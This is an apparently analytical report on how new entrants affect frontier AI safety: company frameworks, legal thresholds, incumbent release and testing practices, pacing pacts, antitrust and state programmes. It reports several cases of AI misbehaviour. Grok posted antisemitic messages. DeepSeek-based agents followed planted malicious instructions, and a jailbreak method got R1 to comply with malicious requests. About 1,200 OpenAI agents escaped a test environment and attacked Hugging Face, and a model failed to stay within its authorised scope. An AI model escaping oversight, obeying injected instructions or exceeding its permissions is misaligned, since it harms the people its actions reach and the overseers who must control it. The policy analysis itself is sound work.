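xAI signed the Seoul commitments and published a draft framework in February 2025. The draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development, and the company promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline. On 9 July it released Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world, without a system card. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler".

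Researchers rarely criticize rival laboratories in public, but some did after xAI released Grok 4. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless and said that the other large laboratories, whatever their faults, at least tested their models for safety and documented the results. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders could not check this, because xAI had not published the results.

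On 20 August, six weeks after the release, xAI published both a system card and a finished framework. Criticism may have sped up publication, but both were already overdue. Incumbents had also been late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March but took about three weeks to publish a short card, and British members of parliament accused it of breaking its Seoul promises. By then, competitors and politicians evidently treated the system card as an obligation, even though no law required one.

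The finished framework is more specific than most, and METR notes its heavy use of numerical benchmarks. But one of its conditions for deployment is undemanding. A model should lie less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether models say things they don't believe under pressure.

METR credits xAI's framework with conditions for halting deployment, but the Future of Life Institute says no procedure connects a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release. These findings are compatible because METR checks whether the framework includes such conditions, while the institute's reviewers assess whether they are binding. The reviewers also criticize "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, including a lack of data on whether its models can automate AI research.

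Around the start of 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and of children, and xAI restricted the feature after regulators in several countries opened investigations. xAI's overall grade fell from D to F that summer. By then it had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, and in September it signed the White House accord. xAI has been fairly willing to join safety agreements, so its signing one is weak evidence of how it will act.

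### Meta: from late adopter to author

Meta published its safety framework in February 2025, just before the Paris summit where the Seoul signatories were due to present theirs. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In it, Meta says it will stop developing a model that reaches the critical risk threshold if it can't reduce the danger. In July 2025, while rebuilding its AI division, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

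Meta's written safety policies have since improved. The Future of Life Institute moved the company from sixth place to fourth and praised its fuller account of how it identifies risks, its provisions about losing control of AI, and its rewards for people who report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. But Meta has no way to audit its framework, and it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which undermines its whistleblower policy. It is also one of the four companies that weakened their promises to pause.

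In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its latest Muse model over safety and security concerns. If that was the main reason, this is the best example so far of a recent entrant delaying a model for safety. There is no evidence for that reason yet beyond his statement, and a company can also delay a model because it isn't good enough. The index's cut-off was in June, so its reviewers couldn't consider the delay.

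Later that month, according to reports that Stan summarises, Zuckerberg proposed an accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text. Meta had refused a different set of rules a little over a year earlier. An entrant can therefore change norms as well as adopt them. The accord Meta helped to write includes controls and audits but doesn't slow anyone down, which would suit a company that is still trying to catch up.

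### DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Seoul list, but in December 2024 they were among seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu, that signed safety commitments through a national industry alliance. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous behaviour and to be more open about them. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute, published a framework with thresholds much like the American ones. Ideas about frontier safety have plainly reached China, but few companies there have published frameworks of their own. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not done so when the index closed.

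In September 2025, DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of R1 in the supplementary material to its *Nature* paper on the model. Outside scientists reviewed the paper before publication, which is rare for a system at this level. The evaluation found that R1 was much easier to misuse without the external filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without that filter.

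CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined DeepSeek's models that same month. When testers used a common method for getting round safeguards, R1's May 2025 version complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI has an interest in the result, but the choice of tests alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Gray Swan later found that open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the most prone to exploiting loopholes.

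Chinese developers answer mainly to their regulator. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their models. The assessment deals largely with forbidden content but also covers some harms that Western developers worry about. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say that leaving everything to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" in the face of highly advanced AI. They credit Z.ai with doing some safety research and Alibaba with disclosing more about how its models misbehave than its Chinese peers do.

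A poor reputation for safety in Washington or London probably does these companies little harm. It might hurt them more if foreign businesses that run their models refused to use unsafe ones, but so far those businesses seem to care more about low prices and free weights than about safety.

### Which entrants the law covers

A law could bind any entrant that meets its thresholds, whatever the founders believe. California's SB 53 imposes its full duties only on developers that pass a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue, including that of affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under the same control, so Meta's advertising income and SpaceX's revenue from rockets and satellites count, but the revenue of an investor with a minority stake does not.

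Suppose a neolab with no revenue has raised $3 billion and spends 2027 training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 requires it to report critical safety incidents to the state and bars it from punishing employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. In February 2028 it releases the model and publishes a transparency report, which for a smaller developer covers basics such as intended uses and restrictions. The model brings in $600 million by December. The neolab becomes a large developer only on 1 January 2029, when it must have a framework and publish summaries of its risk assessments. It could therefore have sold a frontier model for almost eleven months without doing either, and without facing SB 53's fines of up to $1 million per violation, which apply only to large developers.

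New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, so the neolab would probably have qualified before it sold anything. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, including the $500 million revenue test. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also limits its audit requirement to large developers.

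The EU's AI Act has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can add smaller models on other grounds, such as the number of users. But the duties apply only to models on the EU market, so they would not cover a laboratory that keeps its model to itself, as Safe Superintelligence originally planned to do until it had superintelligence.

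Compute thresholds also miss followers. Epoch AI's estimate of R1's training compute is less than half the European threshold and a twenty-fifth of California's. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used too little compute to reach a 10^26 threshold. They also ask whether a developer should count the compute used to produce synthetic training data. The answer could decide whether the law applies to an entrant that distils a rival's model, and the entrant would have a strong incentive to choose the counting method that gives the lowest total.

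One proposal is to regulate companies according to their annual spending on AI research or compute. The table compares this idea with the existing thresholds, using a hypothetical cutoff of $1 billion a year.

| Entrant | California | EU, if it sells there | Spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neolab with no revenue, spending $1.2 billion a year, 2 × 10^26 operations | Lighter duties | Full duties | Covered before its first sale |
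| Large technology firm, 2 × 10^26 operations | Full duties | Full duties | Covered |
| Follower spending $200 million a year, 4 × 10^24 operations | None | Basic duties only | Not covered |

A spending trigger closes the gap for rich neolabs but leaves it open for cheap imitators. That may be acceptable if imitators only reproduce dangers that the leaders' models already pose. It is less acceptable if they release the weights, because then nobody can withdraw the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also want the rules to cover a developer's activities as a whole, such as guarding its algorithmic secrets and watching for sabotage by insiders. Those risks exist before a company has released anything. (State-backed programmes raise separate questions about exemptions.)

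Federal oversight in the United States has so far depended on requests. The executive order of June 2026 asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" that summer at the government's request, and that officials had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models. A government can make such requests only of companies it is already watching. Campaigners objected in a September 2026 letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), that the framework behind the reviews was confidential. This confidentiality prevents entrants from preparing to meet its standard.

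Congress is considering firmer rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, none of which would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. This could apply to a neolab with no product, depending on which developers the final text covers. But most of the Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed, whereas Meta took ten months to get from its restart to a model near the frontier.

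### Do safety rules protect the incumbents?

Many investors and some economists suspect that safety rules mainly keep newcomers out. Compliance has fixed costs, which weigh most on small companies. If a framework, tests and an audit cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of its revenue on them, and one with $20 million would spend half. Incumbents also have a head start in writing the rules. The accord's six signatories plan to meet regularly to set industry standards, and companies outside the group will have no vote. Gan cites legal advice that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

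The objection is strongest against licensing. The MONITOR Act, another of the three bills, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A large company can keep a team in Washington to deal with the regulator and earn money from older models while it waits, but a start-up with a single model and a year's cash can do neither. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that compute thresholds will cover more companies as compute gets cheaper, which could hold back innovation and distract regulators from the most dangerous systems.

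But revenue is a misleading measure for a company funded by investment. The neolab in the example spends $1.2 billion a year, and the same $10 million is less than 1 per cent of that. Incumbents also haven't acted as if the rules would benefit them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, California's stricter bill of 2024, as did investors in start-ups. The laws that did pass favour newcomers, because the revenue tests exempt them from most of the duties.

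That leniency also affects competition. Suppose an entrant is four months behind the leader, and the law requires only the leader to spend an extra month on testing before each release. The gap between their releases shrinks to three months, which gives the leader a new reason to resent the testing. If both have to test, the gap stays at four months. Exempting an entrant close to the frontier therefore rewards it for skipping the tests, even though an accident with its model could hurt as many people as one with the leader's.

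The case for an exemption is much stronger when the entrant is small and far behind. A five-person company training a modest model poses little danger and could easily be overwhelmed by paperwork. Revenue is a poor way to identify such companies, because a neolab with billions in the bank also has no revenue until it starts selling something. Spending would distinguish the two better. Governments could also reduce the fixed cost of compliance by testing entrants' models themselves, as CAISI and its British counterpart already do for some developers, so that a newcomer wouldn't need to build a full testing department before its first release.

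## How established developers respond to an entrant

Incumbents were reacting to new entrants before any law treated the two groups differently. They can react in at least seven ways, and people often cite an example of one reaction as evidence of another. For instance, a company that brings a launch forward may or may not have reduced its testing to do so.

| Response | Why an entrant might prompt it | Likely effect on safety |
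|---|---|---|
| Earlier release | Customers may stay with the first good product they try | Leaves less time to find flaws |
| Shorter testing | Tests can be the last thing holding up a launch | Misses dangers that take months to find |
| Weaker written commitments | A strict promise costs more when a rival has made none | Lets a developer drop a safeguard without breaking its word |
| Less openness | Followers learn from papers and copy models' outputs | Slows imitators, but makes safety claims harder to check |
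| Higher pay | The entrant wants the same researchers | Uncertain |
| Lobbying | Governments can restrict a rival or bind it to the same rules | Depends on the rules |
| Coordination on pace | No incumbent wants to slow down alone | Lowers risk if outsiders join or stay far behind |

### Google after ChatGPT

In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, *The New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". A month later it described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI and to shorten fairness reviews of its products through a "green lane". Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bloomberg later reported that employees who tried Bard before the launch had called it a pathological liar, and that the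 head of a responsible-AI team had overruled colleagues who thought it wasn't ready. She replied that senior managers had approved a limited, experimental launch.

The presentation links the looser reviews to ChatGPT much more directly than the timing alone does. But Google had been letting small groups of the public try another chatbot, LaMDA, since August 2022, so some kind of release was probably coming anyway. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day after Google announced Bard. A threat to search advertising from a company that size would have worried Google regardless of who built the model.

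OpenAI had been doing AI research for years by 2022 but was new to selling products to the public, so the episode is better evidence of how an incumbent defends a market than of what happens when another laboratory reaches the frontier. The reviews that Google shortened dealt with fairness, when testing for dangerous capabilities was not yet a norm.

Google also became less open. According to *The Washington Post*, Jeff Dean told its researchers in February 2023 that the company would hold back papers until it had turned the work into products. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on ideas that Google had published, including the transformer, the design behind almost all language models.

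### OpenAI and others after DeepSeek R1

OpenAI's reaction to DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest case of an established developer citing an entrant as its reason to release products sooner. On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Sam Altman called the model impressive, said that having a new competitor was invigorating, and promised to "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its o3-mini model four days later and deep research, an agent that writes reports from online sources, two days after that.

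Altman said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that o3-mini was about two weeks away, so that model arrived on schedule. Deep research looks more like a hurried launch, because some paying customers had it for about three weeks before OpenAI published its system card. But Google had offered a similar tool with the same name since December, and OpenAI had not previously announced a release date for its own. It is therefore fairly certain that R1 made OpenAI want to move faster, but unclear how much faster it moved.

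DeepSeek's R1 also made OpenAI more open. R1 showed users its full reasoning, and within three weeks of its release OpenAI was showing more of o3-mini's. Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source, and in August 2025 the company released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, after delaying them in July for extra safety tests. An entrant can therefore prompt a release that gets more testing than the incumbent first planned. R1 was not the only influence, however, as Meta's open-weight models had been putting similar pressure on OpenAI for two years.

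Established developers lobbied for restrictions almost as soon as DeepSeek released R1. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that R1 made export controls on chips even more important, and in March OpenAI urged the White House to restrict the use of Chinese models, describing DeepSeek as state-controlled. But Amodei had made the case for export controls in *The Wall Street Journal* two weeks before R1 appeared, so in his case, at least, the entrant strengthened an existing argument.

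### Paying to keep researchers

Meta's restart in 2025 drove up pay for researchers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a report that Meta hired one Apple engineer with a package worth more than $200 million. After Meta hired several of OpenAI's researchers, Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told the remaining staff in a memo that the company was "recalibrating" pay. There is little doubt that Meta's hiring prompted this, but the effect on safety is hard to predict, because higher pay may leave less money for safety work or may keep experienced safety researchers from leaving.

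Competition for staff can also spread good safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes the mechanism but worries that candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about its importance. Amodei grants that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the field.

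### Reports of shorter testing at OpenAI

On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with the tests, that OpenAI now gave its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. GPT-4 had been tested for about six months, and one person who worked on those tests said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of the o3 model had less than a week. METR, which tested o3 shortly before its release, also said that its testing period was relatively short. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it was balancing speed with thoroughness.

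The people who spoke to the newspaper blamed competition, but OpenAI's competitors in 2025 included Google, an incumbent, as well as recent entrants such as xAI. OpenAI also seems to have begun shortening its tests before the entrants released their best models. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into about a week that May. The company launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual conference, eight months before DeepSeek released R1. Rivalry with Google is the likelier reason OpenAI first shortened its tests, and the entrants may have made it harder to lengthen them again.

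Some of the reduction in testing time may have been harmless. GPT-4 was a much bigger step than most later models, so its six months of testing is a high standard for them. A developer that releases more often can also reuse its tests. A fair comparison would count the testers' hours and the dangers they missed, but neither figure is public.

### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Four days after the report on testing, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The other two leading developers have their own versions of the idea.

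| Framework | What can loosen the developer's rules | What it requires first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it adds little to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | No fixed test |
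| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic doesn't have a significant lead | A judgement by its leaders about the lead and the risk |

Google DeepMind recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless everyone adopts them, and says its own adoption may depend on what others do. Anthropic promises to delay development if its leaders think it is ahead and the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. OpenAI's clause has the most demanding conditions, but it may soon change. The company called the framework its foundation in May 2026, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

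One careless entrant could loosen all three sets of rules without anyone breaking a promise:

1. The entrant releases a model that is very good at cyberattacks, with hardly any safeguards.
2. OpenAI confirms this, announces an adjustment, and relaxes its safeguards on models of similar ability while staying a little stricter than the entrant.
3. Google DeepMind can now point to two developers without the full protections, and relaxes its own.
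4. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors now refers to a lower standard. If the entrant is also close behind, Anthropic no longer has to delay anything.

OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, but the condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose the entrant's model already gives 90 out of 100 would-be attackers what they want, and looser safeguards at OpenAI would help two more. OpenAI could reasonably say that two more attackers add little to the overall risk. But if three other developers reason the same way and each helps another two, the total is eight. OpenAI's argument also applies only to misuse, where attackers can switch to the entrant's model. It doesn't cover loss of control, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own agents less likely to escape.

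Different kinds of entrant could also trigger the two clauses. OpenAI's applies only if the entrant is careless, while even a very careful entrant could void Anthropic's promise to delay just by getting close. Most entrants are four to eight months behind, so they will usually reach a given level of danger after the incumbents have passed it. OpenAI's clause would then mostly loosen safeguards on its older models, whereas the condition in Anthropic's policy affects its newest ones.

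A company that expects to break an absolute promise under pressure does better to make a conditional one and announce when it uses the exception. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the exception in its framework so far, and it would have had to announce doing so. Such exceptions predate R1. Anthropic's October 2024 policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without such safeguards. But the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's document isn't much of a commitment even without the exception, because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

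### The restraint of 2026

The leading developers slowed down in 2026 even though they had more well-funded challengers than ever, so pressure from entrants does not always prevail. In July about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on a model called Astra. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. In September OpenAI paused training again and, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI continued the Astra line, and by December Gray Swan had results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

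Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if security and alignment hadn't improved enough. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it is better at spotting misuse. Anthropic also waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and that Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

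OpenAI's restraint followed accidents with its own systems, which entrants had little to do with. Its managers could see the danger directly, whereas in the models of competition nobody has yet observed the risk. Both companies also had some room to slow down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes them as dominating the frontier in September. Meta, an entrant, said it had delayed a model too, so restraint wasn't limited to the leaders.

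Six weeks is still a substantial delay. Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over a rival, or an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese developer. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, which fits Gan's result that a small slowdown at one laboratory may not slow the others. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were launching products in early October too. Most of these were cheaper models or new interfaces, so they are weak evidence of the pace at the frontier.

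Anthropic may also have acted partly from less admirable motives. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a disaster just before the sale would have been very expensive.

### Whether a pact would survive an outsider

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down enough for safety research to catch up. His plan had three steps: independent evaluators with employee-level access inside every frontier company, coordination on pace among developers in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with China. Altman agreed to the evaluators and Musk wrote "Dario is right", but neither endorsed the full plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the idea.

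*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, gives conditions under which such a pact could hold between two profit-seeking firms without a government. In the model, the maximum speed of development is 1, and safety knowledge advances at a slower speed, *g*. Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at a smaller rate, β. A disaster would end both firms' profits. In the simplest version, the hazard rate of a disaster is a constant, λ, whenever technology is ahead of safety.

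If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When λ is below this amount, the extra growth is worth the danger and no pact can last. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. When λ is above this second amount, racing all the time isn't worthwhile, even against a rival that always races. Between the two values, either a race or a pact can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

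If α is 1 a year, β is 0.5 and *g* is 0.5, a hazard rate below 25 per cent a year makes a race certain, and one above 50 per cent rules out permanent racing by both firms. If faster safety research raised *g* to 0.8, these thresholds would fall to 10 and 20 per cent. Incumbents who want a pact have a reason to spend more on safety research, because it makes the pact easier to keep.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle range where a leader faces a rival that always races, like an outsider that will never slow down. Pacing itself until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396 to the leader, while racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so the leader races from the start. But if the rival would also slow down after catching up, the leader does better to wait for it. The pact therefore depends more on what an outsider will do once it reaches the frontier than on how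 fast it is moving now.

If incumbents agree to slow down, how soon an entrant catches up depends on how it makes progress. If they halve their speed, an entrant that is six months behind and keeps going at full speed will catch up in a year. An entrant that relies on distillation would slow down along with them, since it would have fewer new models to copy. A pact could therefore last longer when the entrant is an imitator than when it is well funded and has its own methods.

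How much secrecy a pact can survive depends on the hazard rate, λ. In a second version of the model, a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the result, after a fixed lag. A firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices and starts racing. If the firms in the example discount future profits at 60 per cent a year and λ is 26 per cent, the pact holds only if the lag is shorter than about six weeks. The limit is about seven months when λ is 30 per cent, and a little over two years when λ is 40 per cent. When λ is above 50 per cent, a pact can hold whatever the lag.

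A neolab that releases nothing for years would complicate a pact, even if it were behind, because of the long lag between developing a model and releasing it. Incumbents also lengthen their own lags when they hold back their best models to stop entrants from copying them. This response to one kind of entrant makes it harder to cooperate against the risk from all entrants.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by revealing progress before deployment. But according to thezvi, the developers haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators at the incumbents also can't reveal what an outsider is doing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* says that a data centre training its own successor looks exactly the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

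### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that a court could judge an agreement between AI developers to slow down in two ways. If the court saw it as a bare agreement between rivals to restrict output, it would be illegal "per se", and a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. If the restriction were part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Agreeing to do safety research together while each company sets its own timetable therefore carries much less legal risk than agreeing to slow down together. A statute on cooperative research gives only partial protection.

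The first lawsuit was filed within a week of Amodei's essay. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to AI services sued on 18 September, claiming that a slowdown would reduce the value of what they pay for. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on public statements, including Amodei's statement that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement, and Musk's three-word approval is weak evidence of one. But Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of such cases can deter companies from cooperating on safety.

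Antitrust law thus allows restraint by one company, which rivals can most easily exploit, but threatens agreements on joint restraint, which would prevent this. It also complicates the remedy for secrecy, because if evaluators told each company how far its rivals had got, the companies would be exchanging competitively sensitive information, which Felstead lists as a separate antitrust concern. A company outside the agreement could help or hurt the members' defense in an antitrust case. The members could argue that customers were free to switch to the outsider, but a court might then doubt that the agreement made anyone safer.

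Legislation could remove the need for American developers to agree with each other and prevent a domestic entrant from opting out. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for such a law, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Under his proposal, regulators could block training or release, and a new model much more capable than earlier ones could not help develop its successors for 60 to 90 days. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. By then, eleven weeks after the first essay, Congress had passed nothing.

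Some critics see the proposals themselves as a response to entrants. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls them a way of raising rivals' costs, because a company that already pays for evaluators gains when the state makes its competitors pay too. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, raises the fixed-cost objection on behalf of companies that make small custom models. Amodei's rules would cover only frontier companies, which answers most of Sacks's objection, but a neolab about to reach the frontier could still raise it. As with testing rules, though, exempting that neolab would shrink the incumbents' lead, possibly by two or three months for each waiting period.

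An American law would not bind developers abroad. Amodei would combine it with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote use of data centres, so that Chinese developers couldn't use the time to catch up. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, has called his September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in *The New Indian Express*, models a leader that pauses while a laggard sprints. In the model, the sprint ends when the laggard comes to expect greater harm from a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect.

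## What is different about state-backed programmes

An American law can't bind a foreign government, and it may not bind the American government's own AI programmes either. A state-backed programme can also survive without customers, keep its results secret and have a say in the rules for its competitors. Few governments are using these advantages to train a frontier model themselves. Most instead buy access to models, supply compute or invest in companies that are already competing.

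### What governments are actually doing

President Trump set up the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. It is far smaller than the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, to which it has been compared. After a year, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had committed another $2.5 billion in compute, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Trager et al. note that the Manhattan Project had cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP by 1944, and the same share today would be about $125 billion.

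Most of the Genesis money pays for using AI rather than building it. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 278 awards, of which universities lead 168 and national laboratories 87. The largest is $60 million over three years to deliver nuclear facilities faster. By October the total had reached 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes how the researchers use companies' frontier models through a shared gateway. So the government is mainly a funder and customer, and it gives the incumbents more business.

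One part of the mission is to train Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific work. Arcee AI (2026), a start-up, announced that it would find the compute and train the model, while the national laboratories will supply material and design the tests. People will approve decisions about safety, security and publication, and the model won't get blanket access to the department's systems. These precautions are sensible, but so far they are only plans. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the department also wants other organisations to contribute open-weight models. These plans are unlikely to make OpenAI speed up its own work.

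China's government invests more, but much of the money goes to chips. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), while a national AI fund set up in January 2025 has 60 billion. Many cities subsidise computing with vouchers, and funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu in 2025. The government's main AI plan, AI Plus, focuses on adoption and aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027. State direction can also slow a developer. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, which are weaker than Nvidia's best.

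The Gulf states own a larger share of their AI companies, but these companies mostly don't compete with the leading developers. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs Abu Dhabi's G42. G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala founded the investment company MGX, which has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so it gains whichever of the three wins. G42 is also building a data centre for OpenAI. Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund set up Humain in 2025, which builds data centres, offers Arabic models and has also invested in xAI. K2 Think, a reasoning model that G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released in September 2025, was a modified version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

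South Korea has the most direct plan for catching up. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, gave them chips and data, and asked them to reach 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, planning to drop the weaker teams along the way. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, partly because Naver's model wasn't independent enough, since it used weights from Qwen. A government that wants sovereignty may therefore forbid the shortcuts that bring most entrants close to the frontier.

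| Programme | What the state mainly does | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (US) | Funds research, buys access to models | Science, energy and national security |
| Chinese funds and compute policy | Invests, subsidises compute, directs the choice of chips | Self-sufficiency and wide use; some recipients are near the frontier |
| G42 and MGX (UAE) | Owns companies, builds data centres | Shares in frontier developers and income from compute |
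| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Owns the company | Compute and Arabic-language services |
| AI gigafactories (EU) | Shares the cost of compute | Ability to train very large models in Europe |
| Sovereign AI Unit (UK) | Invests, supplies compute | Strong domestic companies |
| Foundation model project (South Korea) | Supplies chips and data, selects teams | Domestic models close to the frontier |
| Support for a domestic model (Japan) | Funds development | Use in Japanese industry |

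The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories in February 2025, with about 100,000 advanced chips planned for each site. Britain has promised its Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that their government would spend about a trillion yen ($6 billion) over five years on a domestic model. These budgets would pay for respectable models, but they are far smaller than what Meta or Musk has spent. China's programme is the only one outside the United States that supports several developers whose models are less than a year behind the leaders'.

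Most of the other state-backed programmes depend on American chips, which gives Washington some influence over them. In November 2026 Britain, Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and five other countries joined the United States in a declaration on AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) The signatories agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and to protect critical infrastructure. The United States could make safety testing a condition of selling chips, but the two areas covered by the declaration both concern security.

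### Public money, secrecy and military aims

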